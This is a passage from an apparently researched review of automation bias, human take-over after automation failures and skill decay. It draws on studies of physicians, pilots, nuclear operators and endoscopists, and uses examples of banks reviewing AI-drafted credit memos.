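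In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a study of 46 physicians, accuracy rose from 70.8% unaided to 82.6% with AI. But when physicians had been right on their own and the AI then gave a wrong answer, they kept their answer only about 65% of the time. They kept it in 92% of cases when the wrong advice had no citation and in 35% when it had one. Cited and uncited advice may have differed in other ways, but a reviewer of credit memos should be wary of treating a footnote as proof that somebody has checked the number.

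Other experiments found much less harm. In a randomised trial of lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), the AI was wrong in 120 of 5,264 assisted readings. The researchers counted 12 readings (0.2% of the total) in which a pathologist made the diagnosis worse by adopting the AI's error. Overall, AI assistance improved accuracy. Another pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), found an automation bias rate of about 7%. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* concludes that the size of the bias seems to vary with the task, the interface and how accountable people are for the result.

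People also follow wrong advice from other people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which the same incorrect advice reduced doctors' accuracy to a similar extent whether it was labeled as coming from an AI or a human expert. In an office, bad advice from an AI may reach more reviewers than bad advice from a person, because one AI can give the same advice to all of them.

### When checking less makes sense

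Checking a good system less can be sensible. Before their experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI, some of whom said they checked important work closely or let the AI do tasks it had proved good at. Distrust can also lead to worse decisions. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, doctors with access to GPT-4 scored a median of 76% on difficult cases, against 74% for doctors without it, while GPT-4 alone scored 92%, so the doctors would have done better on those cases by deferring more.

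A simple rule says when a check is worth making:

p × d × L > C

Here p is the chance that the work is faulty, d is the chance that a check finds the fault, L is the loss prevented by finding it, and C is the cost of the check. Suppose one memo in 100 is faulty, a check finds 80% of faults, an undetected fault costs the bank $50,000, and each check costs $150 of an analyst's time. A check is then worth $400 on average, so the bank should make it. If the AI improves until only one memo in 1,000 is faulty, the same check is worth $40 and the bank should drop it. But for a loan where a fault would cost $2 million, the check is still worth $1,600.

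The rule justifies checking less only when the reviewer knows the error rate, how much harm errors do, and when the system's reliability has changed. Reviewers often know none of these. They see only the errors they catch, so less careful checking makes the system look better. If 10 memos in 1,000 are faulty, a careful reviewer who catches 80% will find 8. A less careful one who catches 30% will find 3, and may conclude that the AI has improved and needs even less checking.

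A reviewer who skips a check is also rarely the person harmed by the error. Skipping it saves a reviewer with an hourly target ten minutes, but a borrower who is mistakenly refused a loan may lose a business. The governing body has to estimate that loss, because the reviewer has little reason to.

Changes in reliability are especially hard to notice one case at a time. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, which warns of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone evaluated it independently. As Sánchez recounts, a study of 38,455 hospital stays then found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and that about 88% of its alerts were false. Doctors who saw one patient's alert at a time could not have discovered this. An AI that drafts credit memos could get worse after a software update, or when the bank starts lending to an unfamiliar industry, without any single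 memo looking odd.

An organisation can meet these conditions by measuring how often memos are faulty. If careful analysts redo 300 randomly chosen memos from the original accounts and find no serious faults, the organisation can be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of memos have serious faults, provided the analysts would have found them. It can then decide to check fewer memos, set a higher checking rate for large loans, and measure again after each update. A reviewer who gradually drifts into checking less does so without this evidence.

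### Keeping reviewers checking

Planting known errors interrupts the run of good results that makes reviewers complacent, and it can also help against the decline in vigilance as a watch goes on. In the gauge experiment, people kept checking when the system's performance varied. Planted errors imitate that variation without making the real system worse. The programmers' improvement from 28% to 51% after seeing their results also supports planting errors, although some of it may have come from practice.

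The benefit may fade quickly. The programmers caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, too few to determine how often to plant errors, but they suggest that one planted error a month would do little. Starting early may also help, because the *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites research showing that people's first experiences with a system strongly shape how they use it later.

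The choice of planted errors also matters. The share of silent defects that programmers fixed ranged from 8% in one task to 75% in another. A bank that plants only arithmetic mistakes may train its reviewers to redo sums and overlook a forecast built on an implausible assumption. Planted errors can also measure reviewers' skill, but that takes more careful design.

Another approach is to warn reviewers about particular cases. Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges*, a trial with 72 physicians with AI training and six cases, three of which came with wrong recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Half the physicians saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus an accuracy rating and a traffic light for each recommendation, which the researchers derived from three other language models. They scored 7.6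 percentage points higher than the other half. The 95% confidence interval ran from 1.4 to 13.9 points, so the true benefit could be small, and the trial cannot separate the effect of the benchmark figure from that of the traffic light. The warnings also require reviewers to trust more models, which will be of little help when all the models make the same mistake.

The form of an explanation can matter too. *LLM Reasoning Format Shapes Radiology Accuracy* describes an experiment with 101 American radiologists. Step-by-step reasoning from the AI improved their diagnoses most, while a list of possible diagnoses made them more likely to follow wrong advice. A bank may therefore need to test software for reviewing memos with wrong memos as well as right ones before choosing a format.

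Yu and colleagues propose rotating reviewers so that nobody handles too large a share of the AI's work. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) also recommends rotation, and training people to recognise "approval fatigue", in which users who keep approving an agent's requests stop paying attention to them. Neither paper tests these remedies. Rotation should help if reviewers grow complacent as they use a system more, but less if everyone on the rota already uses the same AI and has formed the same opinion of it.

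Yu and colleagues also suggest auditing long runs of approvals, but they did not test this idea either. A long run is weak evidence of careless review unless the auditor knows how often the memos are wrong. If 1% of memos are faulty, a reviewer who catches every fault still has about a 37% chance of approving 100 in a row. To learn whether a reviewer had missed anything, an auditor would have to redo a sample of the approved memos. The sample should include some memos from reviewers with shorter runs for comparison.

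The case for limiting how much each person reviews is plausible, but the evidence is mostly indirect. In the gauge experiment, people became complacent when they had other work to do. The programmers spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they did not, though fixing a defect itself takes time. *Stuck on Suggestions* tested time pressure directly and found no increase in how often automation bias occurred, perhaps because there were too few cases to detect one, but the bias did seem to be more severe. An organisation could set an initial limit based on how long a careful check takes, then vary it between teams to see whether those with fewer files catch more of the planted errors.

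## Taking over in a control room when automation fails

A supervisor has to check a machine's work and also take over when the machine stops or goes so badly wrong that a person must do its task. Taking over means noticing the failure, diagnosing it, choosing a response and carrying it out. A supervisor who is out of the loop can lose time or make mistakes at every step.

Researchers attribute much of this difficulty to a loss of situation awareness. Endsley, in *Flight Crews & Modern Aircraft* (2000), describes perception, understanding and prediction as its three levels. A plant operator might see that a tank is 80% full, understand that it is filling because an outlet valve has closed, and expect it to overflow in ten minutes. An operator who just reads the gauge has reached only the first level and may see no reason to act.

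### From noticing to acting

A 1995 crash near Cali, Colombia, shows the steps clearly, although in a cockpit rather than a control room. As Endsley recounts, a highly experienced crew was flying a Boeing 757 from Miami and running late. The first officer flew while the captain programmed the flight computer and talked to air traffic control, which had no radar there. The crew accepted the controller's offer of a different runway, so they had to find new charts and enter a new route during the descent. The captain typed "R" for a radio beacon called Rozo, which the chart marked with that letter. In the computer's database, R meant Romeo, a beacon near Bogotá, so the plane banked left, away from Cali.

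The crew took more than a minute to notice that the plane had turned away from Cali. They were busy and trusted the computer, which was working normally and reported no fault. They then spent several minutes trying to understand what it was doing. Turning back towards Cali solved only half the problem, because the plane was still descending. The pilots knew their altitude, but Endsley found no indication that they knew how close the mountains were. Their display showed the route clearly but not the terrain. The ground-proximity warning sounded too late, and 159 people died.

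Automation can hide the signs of a failure, which delays operators in noticing it. *Out-of-the-Loop Performance Problems and the Use of Intermediate Levels of Automation* (Kaber and Endsley, 1997) describes a Boeing 747 whose autopilot compensated for a gradually failing engine. The pilots did not know about the engine until the autopilot failed, and the jet fell thousands of feet before they regained control just above the ocean.

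Diagnosis is harder for someone who has not been following events. People who run a plant by hand know which valve they just moved and can connect it with what happens next, while someone supervising automation has to reconstruct the sequence from the displays. At the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979, a relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. A lamp on the control panel showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, but the operators took it to mean the valve was shut. More than two hours passed before anyone closed the backup valve behind it.

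Unlike a manual operator, a supervisor must also decide whether to correct the automation or abandon it. Endsley uses the term "automation fixation" for continuing to reprogram a system when it might be better to fly by hand. The last step, acting, depends on practised skill, which may have faded.

These accidents show that experienced crews can lose track of what is happening. Endsley reports that poor situation awareness was a major cause of 88% of the human-error accidents in a review covering major airlines from 1989 to 1992. But accident records leave out the flights on which a crew took over smoothly, and investigators know in hindsight what the crew should have been looking at. To find out whether automation makes take-overs worse, researchers have to vary the automation and then make it fail.

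### Making the automation fail

In 1995, Endsley and Kiris tested how people take over from failed automation, using a navigation task and an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions using stored rules. They varied how much control people kept, then made the expert system fail and measured how long people took to decide without it. People with low situation awareness took longer. Those who had kept part of the decision generally did better than those who had handed over all of it. Endsley and Kiris attributed this to people understanding a situation less well when they passively receive decisions than when they work them out.

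Participants had no other task, so competing work cannot explain the result, although it could in the gauge experiment on complacency. If the proposed explanation is right, giving supervisors fewer other duties will not fully solve the problem.

Kaber and Endsley looked more closely at which parts of a task to automate. Thirty students watched coloured boxes of different sizes move towards the centre of a screen, and earned points by eliminating them before they arrived. Nobody could eliminate every box, so the students needed a strategy. The study compared ten ways of dividing the work between student and computer, from the computer giving no help to it doing the whole task. In some trials the computer handed control back three times without warning, for a minute each time. In others the experimenters froze the screen and asked the students what was on it, what it meant and what would happen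 next.

While the automation was working, students dealt with the most boxes when they chose the strategy and the computer helped carry it out. They did worse when the computer also helped devise the strategy. But *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999), a fuller account of this research, found that handing over the work of carrying out the task made it harder to recover after a failure. According to Endsley's slides, people recovered most slowly when they had been able to queue tasks for the computer in advance. Someone who has queued the next ten actions has little reason to keep watching the screen, and may not know which of them the computer had finished when it stopped.

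The overall degree of automation hardly predicted how well these students recovered, and their situation awareness tended to rise as automation increased. The two experiments had conflicting results on both points, and each used a single simple task.

### Combining eighteen experiments

In 2014 Onnasch and colleagues combined 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation, to test whether more automation helps more while it works and does more harm when it fails. Researchers call this pattern the lumberjack effect, after the saying that the higher the tree, the harder it falls.

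Few of the original papers reported the size of their effects, so the researchers used rankings. Within each experiment they ranked the systems by degree of automation, ranked them again by how well people performed, and calculated how far the two orders agreed. The measure, Kendall's τ ("tau"), works by comparing the systems in pairs. Leaving ties aside:

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in the opposite order) ÷ all pairs

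Suppose an experiment compares working by hand, software that diagnoses faults, and software that also recommends a repair. If people recover worse with more automation in all three pairs of conditions, τ is −1. If they recover better with more automation in one pair and worse in the other two, τ is −0.33.

| Outcome | Experiments | Average τ with degree of automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | .509 |
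| Manual performance after a complete failure | 9 | −.337 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −.294 |

All three averages are in the direction expected from the lumberjack effect, but the benefit is much better established than the harms. Of the nine experiments on manual performance after a failure, five found that it was worse with more automation, three found little or no relationship, and one tended toward the opposite result. For situation awareness, five experiments found a loss, four found no effect and two found a gain. The statistical tests were one-sided, meaning they counted only effects in the expected direction. Two-sided tests would have roughly doubled the p-values for the two harms, to about .06 and .10, both above the usual threshold of .05.

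The correlations also cannot be used to measure how much worse people performed. The researchers treated two systems as tied unless the difference was statistically significant, so a small but significant delay counted in full, while a long delay in a small experiment could be treated as a tie. The awareness figure is especially hard to interpret because it includes indirect evidence. The researchers counted it as a loss of awareness when people followed wrong advice or missed a fault that the automation did not flag, although those people may have known the system's state and deferred to the machine anyway.

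The most important finding for deciding what to automate came from a follow-up analysis of six of the experiments, which compared automation that only gathers or analyses information with automation that also selects or carries out actions. In a plant, this is the difference between software that reports a pump losing pressure and software that tells the operator to shut it down. The correlation with routine performance rose to .68, and that with manual performance after a failure fell to −.90. Onnasch and colleagues concluded that harm is most likely when automation goes from analysing information to selecting actions. They suggest that choosing an action helps people understand and remember the situation, much as people remember words better when they produce them than when they read them.

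That −.90 is weaker evidence than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure, and both came from members of the team that wrote the meta-analysis. The team also looked for this pattern after seeing the main results. The idea is plausible and fits what Endsley and Kiris found, but two experiments cannot establish a general boundary, let alone show where it lies for an AI report that gives a risk score without a recommendation.

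Where people may have to take over from automation, Onnasch and colleagues advised keeping them involved in choosing and carrying out actions. They rejected the simple rule that a medium degree of automation is best, because each increase seemed to add some risk.

### Licensed crews and a stuck valve

Students took part in 14 of the 18 experiments. Professionals know their plant far better than students know a task they have just learned, so they may find it easier to keep track of the process while automation runs it. Jamieson and Skraaning (2020) tested this with licensed crews in a full-scope nuclear simulator, which reproduces a whole control room (*The Absence of Degree of Automation Trade-Offs in Complex Work Settings*).

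Eight crews used a computer system that guided them through operating procedures. Its level of automation varied across four scenarios, from manual to highly automated. Each scenario began with a routine test of the pressure relief system, lasting about half an hour. One relief valve stuck open, as at Three Mile Island, and the crew had to close a backup valve. The experimenters then introduced a second problem, such as a leak or a failed pump, and finally an automatic reactor shutdown, which made the faulty valve matter again while the crew was dealing with other problems.

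Jamieson and Skraaning found that situation awareness rose with the degree of automation, the opposite of what the lumberjack effect predicts. They found no reliable effect of the degree of automation on workload or on how well crews handled the failure. They advised designers to be careful about applying results from simple tasks to complex work.

Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues (2020), in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*, replied that the experiment did not properly test the lumberjack effect, which concerns what happens when the software's help disappears or is wrong. In the experiment, a valve failed while the software kept working, and more help from working software could easily make a broken valve easier to manage. The experiment also did not measure routine performance, so it could not show whether crews did better in normal running but worse later.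 With only eight crews, it might also have missed a real difference.

They also objected to the measure of situation awareness. After each scenario, operators rated how important various plant readings had been, and the researchers compared these ratings with experts' ratings. An operator can know that a valve's position is important without knowing whether the valve is open. Wickens and colleagues thought the operators' own opinions deserved more weight. In Jamieson and Skraaning's slides, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*, operators reported more difficulty with the procedures as automation increased, a statistically clear effect.

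Jamieson and Skraaning answered some of these criticisms. When the valve stuck, the software could not go on to its next step, so the crew did lose its help. Endsley, who shares most of the other criticisms, accepts that this was a realistic kind of failure. Jamieson and Skraaning also added data from two more scenarios in the same series and again found no effect on response time or performance, this time with a 94% chance of detecting an effect of the size they assumed. As for the operators' opinions, people may find unfamiliar software difficult without performing worse.

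The larger dataset weakens the objection about the number of crews, but routine performance is still unmeasured, and the questionnaire remains poor evidence that crews knew the current state of the plant. The experiment therefore gives some reason to doubt that highly automated procedures make trained crews worse at handling a plant fault. It provides much less evidence about how crews perform when their software confidently recommends the wrong valve. Wickens and colleagues call the application of their model to real workplaces an open question.

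### Other evidence from realistic work

Jamieson and Skraaning relied on more than one experiment. An earlier test in a French nuclear simulator did measure routine performance, and found that people worked more efficiently with automated procedures. It found no effect on their handling of failures, situation awareness or workload. Automation therefore helped without the expected drawback, but most participants were engineers who worked alone and did not have to use the software. In a 2009 experiment in Norway, automation took a simulated plant from a cold start to half power while operators stepped in when systems failed. The researchers identified 17 probable cases of operators being out of the loop, had specialists examine them, and concluded that performance had not dropped as expected.

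In their 2018 reply to Kaber, Jamieson and Skraaning also re-examined the four experiments in the meta-analysis that did not use students. One, with airline pilots, found better routine performance with more automation. Another, with military personnel working outside their specialism, found worse routine performance. The other two found no effect on anything they measured. Two of the four were very small, so their failure to find a harm is only weak evidence that there was none.

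Results from other professionals suggest that situation awareness can fall while performance improves. Willems and Heiney (2002), in *Decision Support Automation Research in the En Route Air Traffic Control Environment*, had 16 certified controllers handle simulated traffic with paper strips, electronic strips that flagged conflicts between aircraft, or software that also let them try out solutions. More automation lowered situation awareness, and the controllers who assist with planning looked less at the radar screen and more at the software. Yet where expert observers saw a difference in performance, they rated it better under the more automated conditions. Tao reports a similar pattern in a comparison of nuclear emergency procedures on paper, on screen and in a more automated form. With the most automated version, operators performed well with less mental work but were less aware of the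 situation.

A plant manager who looked only at performance and workload would choose the most automated version in both cases. That could be right if the software almost never fails or if operators have plenty of time to catch up. Otherwise the manager needs to know what happens when the software stops, which these comparisons of procedures and tools do not establish.

The disagreement may arise partly because the degree of automation in a real plant is hard to measure. When Jamieson and Skraaning reanalysed a 1998 nuclear experiment, they tried to rank six scenarios by counting which automatic devices were active and for how long. Different reasonable formulas gave different rankings, and they could justify almost any order. They also quote a US aviation report, which found that several airlines first told pilots to think in terms of fixed levels of automation, then dropped the idea because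 pilots combine the autopilot's functions in ways that do not fit a simple ranking. A governing body can avoid the problem by listing which tasks the machine does and asking what happens if each one stops.

### What counts as a failure

The dispute over the valve led Skraaning and Jamieson to a broader argument about what counts as an automation failure, in *The Failure to Grasp Automation Failure* (2024). Counting only broken aids excludes many of the situations that surprise operators, but if every unwelcome surprise counts, almost any bad outcome qualifies and no experiment can test the theory. Skraaning and Jamieson drew on three aviation events to propose a classification between these extremes.

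Some failures are simple, such as a loss of power or a programming error. Others arise from the system as a whole: the automation works as its designers intended but receives false data, meets conditions they did not plan for, or hides a broken part by compensating for it. A third group comes from poor interaction design, for example when a system changes mode without making this obvious. People's misunderstandings, such as those due to poor training, are a separate category.

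The computer at Cali did exactly what the captain told it to do, so on the narrowest definition, no automation failed in that accident. Cooke, in *Expanding Human Response to Automation Failures to Sociotechnical Systems*, would widen the analysis further, to all the people and machines involved. That would bring in the controller, the charts and the database, all of which contributed. Skraaning and Jamieson resist going that far because it would make a controlled experiment much harder to build.

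The definition affects how to read the meta-analysis, whose measure of manual performance covered complete breakdowns, in which people had to resume a task that the machine had stopped doing. Kaber and Endsley's students also got full control back. A complete breakdown may be obvious, so these experiments mainly test whether people can work out what to do and do it. At Cali, the computer kept running normally. Without an obvious breakdown to alert them, the crew took more than a minute to notice that the plane was off course and spent several more trying to work out why.

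AI used for office work often fails in the same quiet way. Suppose an agent monitors the collateral behind a bank's loans, and one supplier of property values stops updating its data. The agent keeps producing normal-looking reports from old prices, and the bank may lend for months against buildings that have lost a fifth of their value before anybody notices. Taking over from the agent would then be easy, since a banker would have days to telephone a valuer. Practising for the day the agent goes offline would do little to prevent those loans.

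### Showing operators what the machine is doing

If people lose track because they cannot see what the automation is doing, a better display should help. Researchers call this transparency. A presentation from NASA's online academy states that transparency can reduce the extra problems that highly automated systems cause when they fail. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) argues that human factors specialists should concentrate on transparency. On this view, a display should show the automation's state and behaviour clearly, both when it fails and when it works as designed but is leading the crew into danger.

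The Cali crash supports that argument. Endsley points out that the flight computer's display showed clearly whether the plane was on its programmed route but did little to help pilots judge whether the route made sense. The crew could have checked the route against a paper chart, but the chart and the computer used different names for the same points, and people under time pressure tend to rely on the most prominent display. Endsley recommends combining the route, the descent and the terrain in one display, and training pilots to recognise when to switch to less automation.

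Several experiments have found that clearer displays reduce the trouble people have when automation fails. Onnasch and colleagues found no such effect across their 18 experiments, but they had too few to rule it out. Jamieson and Skraaning, who have studied transparency in nuclear simulators, have urged colleagues to temper their enthusiasm for it.

More information on the screen is not always better if it comes with more automation. Hall and colleagues (2023) compared types of computer-based procedures for nuclear operators. The simplest type shows the same instructions as a paper manual. Another adds plant indicators, and a third also adds controls so that the operator can act from the same screen. Some of the performance benefits appeared with procedures that included indicators but not controls, possibly because operators who must go to a separate control get another look at the plant.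 The result does not show whether these operators would take over better after a failure.

For the bank with the stale property values, the report would need to show the date of each valuation and mark any that should have changed but had not. A longer explanation of the agent's reasoning would probably not help, because the reasoning was sound and the data were old. The bank could test the display by freezing one data feed in a copy of the system, without telling the reviewers which one, and timing how long they take to notice, to name the cause and to decide which loans to re-examine. If they take a week to notice and ten minutes to do the rest, the bank should fix the display before spending money on take-over drills.

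## Whether people lose skills that AI performs for them

Suppose a bank's AI goes down for a week and its analysts write poor credit memos without it. One analyst wrote good memos for years but has forgotten how, which is deskilling. A younger analyst has used AI since starting the job and never learned how. A third could still write a good memo but sees no reason to spend six hours on one when the AI will be back on Monday.

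Three analysts might write equally bad memos because one has forgotten the skill, one never learned it, and one isn't trying. The first needs practice, the second needs training, and the third needs a reason to try. To show that people lost a skill, researchers have to measure their unaided performance before and after they began using AI, ideally alongside similar people who never used it. To show that people never acquired a skill, researchers can compare learners who had AI with learners who did not. Lack of effort is harder to isolate because people may do less on a test than they are able to.

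### Which skills fade fastest

*Factors That Influence Skill Decay and Retention* (Arthur, Bennett and colleagues, 1998) combined 189 results from 53 articles on what happens when people learn a task and then stop doing it. Immediately after training there was almost no loss. After more than a year without practice, average performance had fallen by 1.4 standard deviations. If scores follow a bell curve, someone who was average after training would then score below about 92% of newly trained people.

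Skills that depend on thinking faded faster than physical ones, and accuracy faded faster than speed. Skill at tasks invented for the laboratory faded faster than skill at real tasks such as typing or flying. Earlier reviews summarised by Arthur and colleagues found that the best protection was overlearning, which means continuing to practise a task after learning to do it. About 88% of the results came from laboratories, so the rates may be too pessimistic for someone who has done a job for twenty years.

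A larger meta-analysis of 457 reports, *Procedural skill retention and decay* (2025), estimates that people who stop using a skill lose half the accuracy they gained from training after about six and a half months, and half the speed after about 13 months. It covers only skills with a physical component, so it applies better to landing an aeroplane than to reading a balance sheet. If analysis follows the same pattern, an analyst who goes back to writing memos unaided may work at close to the old pace but make more mistakes, and a manager would take longer to notice mistakes than slower work.

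These figures describe people who stopped doing a task completely, whereas someone who supervises a machine still sees the task every day. Arthur and colleagues counted mental rehearsal as practice, so they left out studies that involved it. By that standard, an analyst who works out a view of the borrower before reading the AI's memo is still practising, while one who skims the memo and signs it is much closer to the people in these studies.

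### Pilots who rarely fly by hand

In a 1971 study, Mengelkoch and colleagues trained pilots to fly on instruments, then tested them again after four months without flying. The pilots could still scan the instruments and handle the controls, but they had become much worse at recalling procedures, keeping track of their position and recognising abnormal situations.

Airline pilots fly regularly, but mostly through automation. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, tested 16 Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged almost 18,000 flight hours, in a simulator. Only two said they practised at least sometimes with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that tells the pilot which way to steer, turned off. Yet when the pilots flew an arrival that way, they went off course in only one of 48 assignments. They strayed from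 their assigned speed and altitude more often than with the autopilot on, but the difference was not statistically significant.

The pilots did much worse at navigating without the flight computer, which none of them practised. Seven of the 16 were off by at least two nautical miles at the point where a pilot who can't see the runway must give up the landing. Three descended below the minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the approach. Only one pilot made no significant error. Nearly all of them could still tune the radio equipment and fly to a beacon, so they had not forgotten how the equipment worked. They made errors because they did not keep checking the chart, working out where they were and preparing for what came next.

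The experimenters also switched off the warning system and made the pilot's own altimeter read incorrectly, while the other altimeters in the cockpit still worked. All 16 pilots remarked that something was wrong, but only 11 compared their altimeter with the others, and 12 strayed more than 300 feet from their assigned altitude. Pilots who reported practising for puzzling instrument readings did no better on any of the failures, perhaps because airlines rehearse only a few familiar failures.

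Casner and colleagues asked the pilots about every two minutes what they were thinking about. Those whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of .56). The researchers suspect that whether pilots keep their thinking skills depends on whether they follow what the automation is doing. That is plausible, but pilots who were always weaker at navigation might also daydream more. Nobody had tested these 16 people earlier in their careers, so the evidence that they once navigated better is their training and licences.

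*Flying the Needles* (Haslbeck and Hoermann, 2016) found that handling skills can fade too. The study tested 126 randomly selected pilots from one European airline. In the test, the autopilot and flight director failed eight minutes before landing at Munich, in gusty wind and low cloud (Haslbeck, Hoermann and Gontar, 2018, *Stirring the Pot*). Long-haul pilots, who had made only two to four landings in the previous month, strayed further from the ideal path than short-haul pilots, who had made about 16. Recent practice predicted a pilot's precision better than total flight hours or years since flight school. Long-haul captains averaged about 15,000 hours, more than four times as many as short-haul first officers, but their experience did not make up for the lack of recent landings.

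The short-haul pilots flew an Airbus A320 and the long-haul pilots an A340. Airbus designed the two to handle alike, but Haslbeck and colleagues acknowledge that the aircraft could explain part of the difference. Long-haul pilots would also make few landings even without automation, so the result is better evidence about the effects of lack of practice than about the effects of automation.

The two experiments conflict less than they seem to, because Casner and colleagues counted large errors by 16 pilots, while the German team measured small deviations by 126. Pilots who rarely fly by hand may become less precise without becoming dangerous. Analysts have more reason to worry about the navigation results, because their work is mostly keeping track of a situation and noticing what does not fit.

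### The colonoscopy dispute

Medicine offers a more direct test of AI because hospitals already track how often doctors find what they are looking for. During a colonoscopy, an endoscopist withdraws a camera through the bowel and looks for growths called polyps. Some polyps, called adenomas, can become cancerous. A doctor's adenoma detection rate is the share of their colonoscopies in which they find at least one adenoma. AI systems now mark suspected polyps on the screen as the camera moves.

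Four Polish centres introduced an AI system for colonoscopy in late 2021, then used it for some colonoscopies and not others, depending on the date. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) compared the colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before and the three months after the system was introduced. The adenoma detection rate fell from 28.4% (226 of 795) to 22.4% (145 of 648). After adjustment for differences between patients, the odds of finding an adenoma without AI were 31% lower once the centres had started using it. The 19 endoscopists had an average of 28 years' experience, and each had performed over 2,000 colonoscopies.

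Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, warns that the patients in the two periods may have differed in ways the researchers did not measure. It is also unclear whether the later patients who went without AI were chosen at random. The researchers did not report how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects how much they find. However, the share of women fell from 62% to 55%, which makes the result more convincing because men have more adenomas, so the detection rate should have risen.

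Okumura and colleagues (2025), in *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection*, found no such decline. Their hospital put AI in half of its examination rooms and followed results from 2021 to 2023. After matching similar patients, they compared 2,356 colonoscopies with AI and 2,356 without, keeping a running tally of each group's successes and failures. Doctors who started with a detection rate of at least 25% maintained a higher rate in the rooms without AI, and the others showed no significant change.

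An editorial on that study, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, calls the result reassuring but notes that developers of the AI system were on the research team. The matching may also have been imperfect. The researchers' *Reply to Henry and East* acknowledges that doctors found 31 invasive cancers in the group without AI and 16 in the group with it, and attributes the gap mainly to unmeasured differences between patients. Over three years, doctors may improve for other reasons, which could hide a loss of skill caused by AI.

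The newest study, *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), followed 13 Norwegian endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies before, during and after AI use. It measured how often they found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres. Among the seven inexperienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% before AI to 39.5% with it, then fell to 36.3% without it. After adjustment for differences between patients, the rate after AI use was almost the same as the rate before. The rate for the six experienced doctors did not change significantly, at 28.3% before, 26.7% during and 27.2% after.

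| | Budzyń and colleagues | Okumura and colleagues | Pedersen and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colonoscopies without AI | 1,443 | 2,356 | 3,274 |
| Doctors | 19, all experienced | No beginners | 7 inexperienced, 6 experienced |
| Timing of the unaided work | Three months before AI and three months after it arrived | Three years alongside AI use | Before AI use and after it ended |
| What counted as a success | An adenoma of any size | An adenoma of any size | A polyp of at least 5 mm |
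| Unaided performance | Fell by 6 points | Did not decline | Did not change significantly |

The Norwegian study could have missed a real loss of skill. It had about a 90% chance of detecting a drop as large as the Polish one in its experienced group, but only about a 60% chance in its inexperienced group, partly because three of the seven doctors in that group performed 25 colonoscopies or fewer after the AI was gone. These estimates use the standard formula for comparing two percentages and ignore variation between doctors. Six of the 13 doctors ended up with lower rates than they started with and five with higher ones, but this is weak evidence about individuals because a doctor's rate over 100 colonoscopies can easily move by six points through luck.

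Pedersen and colleagues suggest that the effect is temporary. The Polish doctors were still using AI on some days but not others, whereas the Norwegians had stopped using it. If doctors need only a few weeks to readjust, an average over several months would barely show the effect. Such a short-lived effect seems more like a habit of searching less actively than a lost skill, and an eye-tracking study did find that people's eyes move less across the screen when AI is marking polyps. But Okumura's doctors also switched between working with and without AI, and their detection did not decline, so this explanation cannot reconcile all three studies.

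Polyp size may explain part of the difference. In Poland, doctors found just as many advanced adenomas per colonoscopy after AI arrived (0.063, compared with 0.062 before), so any loss probably involved less serious growths, many of them small. The Norwegian study did not count polyps under 5 millimetres, so it would have missed a loss limited to those. Polyp size doesn't explain Okumura's result either. A brief dip in the first months could explain it if doctors recovered later, and so could an unmeasured difference between patients in either study.

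A lasting six-point loss among experienced doctors now looks unlikely. A smaller or temporary loss remains possible, but the evidence for it comes mainly from one before-and-after comparison, which Sánchez calls a signal that needs further testing. Researchers could settle the dispute by randomly assigning endoscopists to work with or without AI, then regularly measuring how many adenomas of each size both groups find without AI.

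### Learning with AI

Experienced doctors had decades of practice before AI arrived. Beginners may never get that practice, a problem that some medical educators call "never-skilling".

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) asked 52 programmers to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had access to an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to the AI company Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the research. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

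The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill people need to supervise AI. Programmers without AI ran into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them on their own, which probably taught them this skill.

How people used the AI seemed to matter a great deal. The four who had it write everything finished fastest, in 19.5 minutes on average, but scored 39% on the quiz. Seven who asked only about concepts took 22 minutes and scored 65%, about as well as people without AI. Two who had the AI write the code and then asked it how the code worked scored 86%. These groups are tiny, and people chose their own approach, so the better scores may reflect more curious or more capable programmers. The quiz also came straight after the tasks, so it did not measure what people remembered a month later.

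*AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three randomised experiments, with 1,222 people, that tried to measure effort as well as ability. Some participants practised fractions or reading questions with an AI that could give them the answers. The researchers then removed the AI without warning and gave everyone three more questions to do alone. Participants could skip any question, and their pay did not depend on how many they got right.

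| | Solved, after AI | Solved, never had AI | Skipped, after AI | Skipped, never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first experiment | 57% | 74% | 20% | 11% |
| Fractions, second experiment | 71% | 77% | 10% | 7% |
| Reading | 76% | 89% | 8% | 1% |

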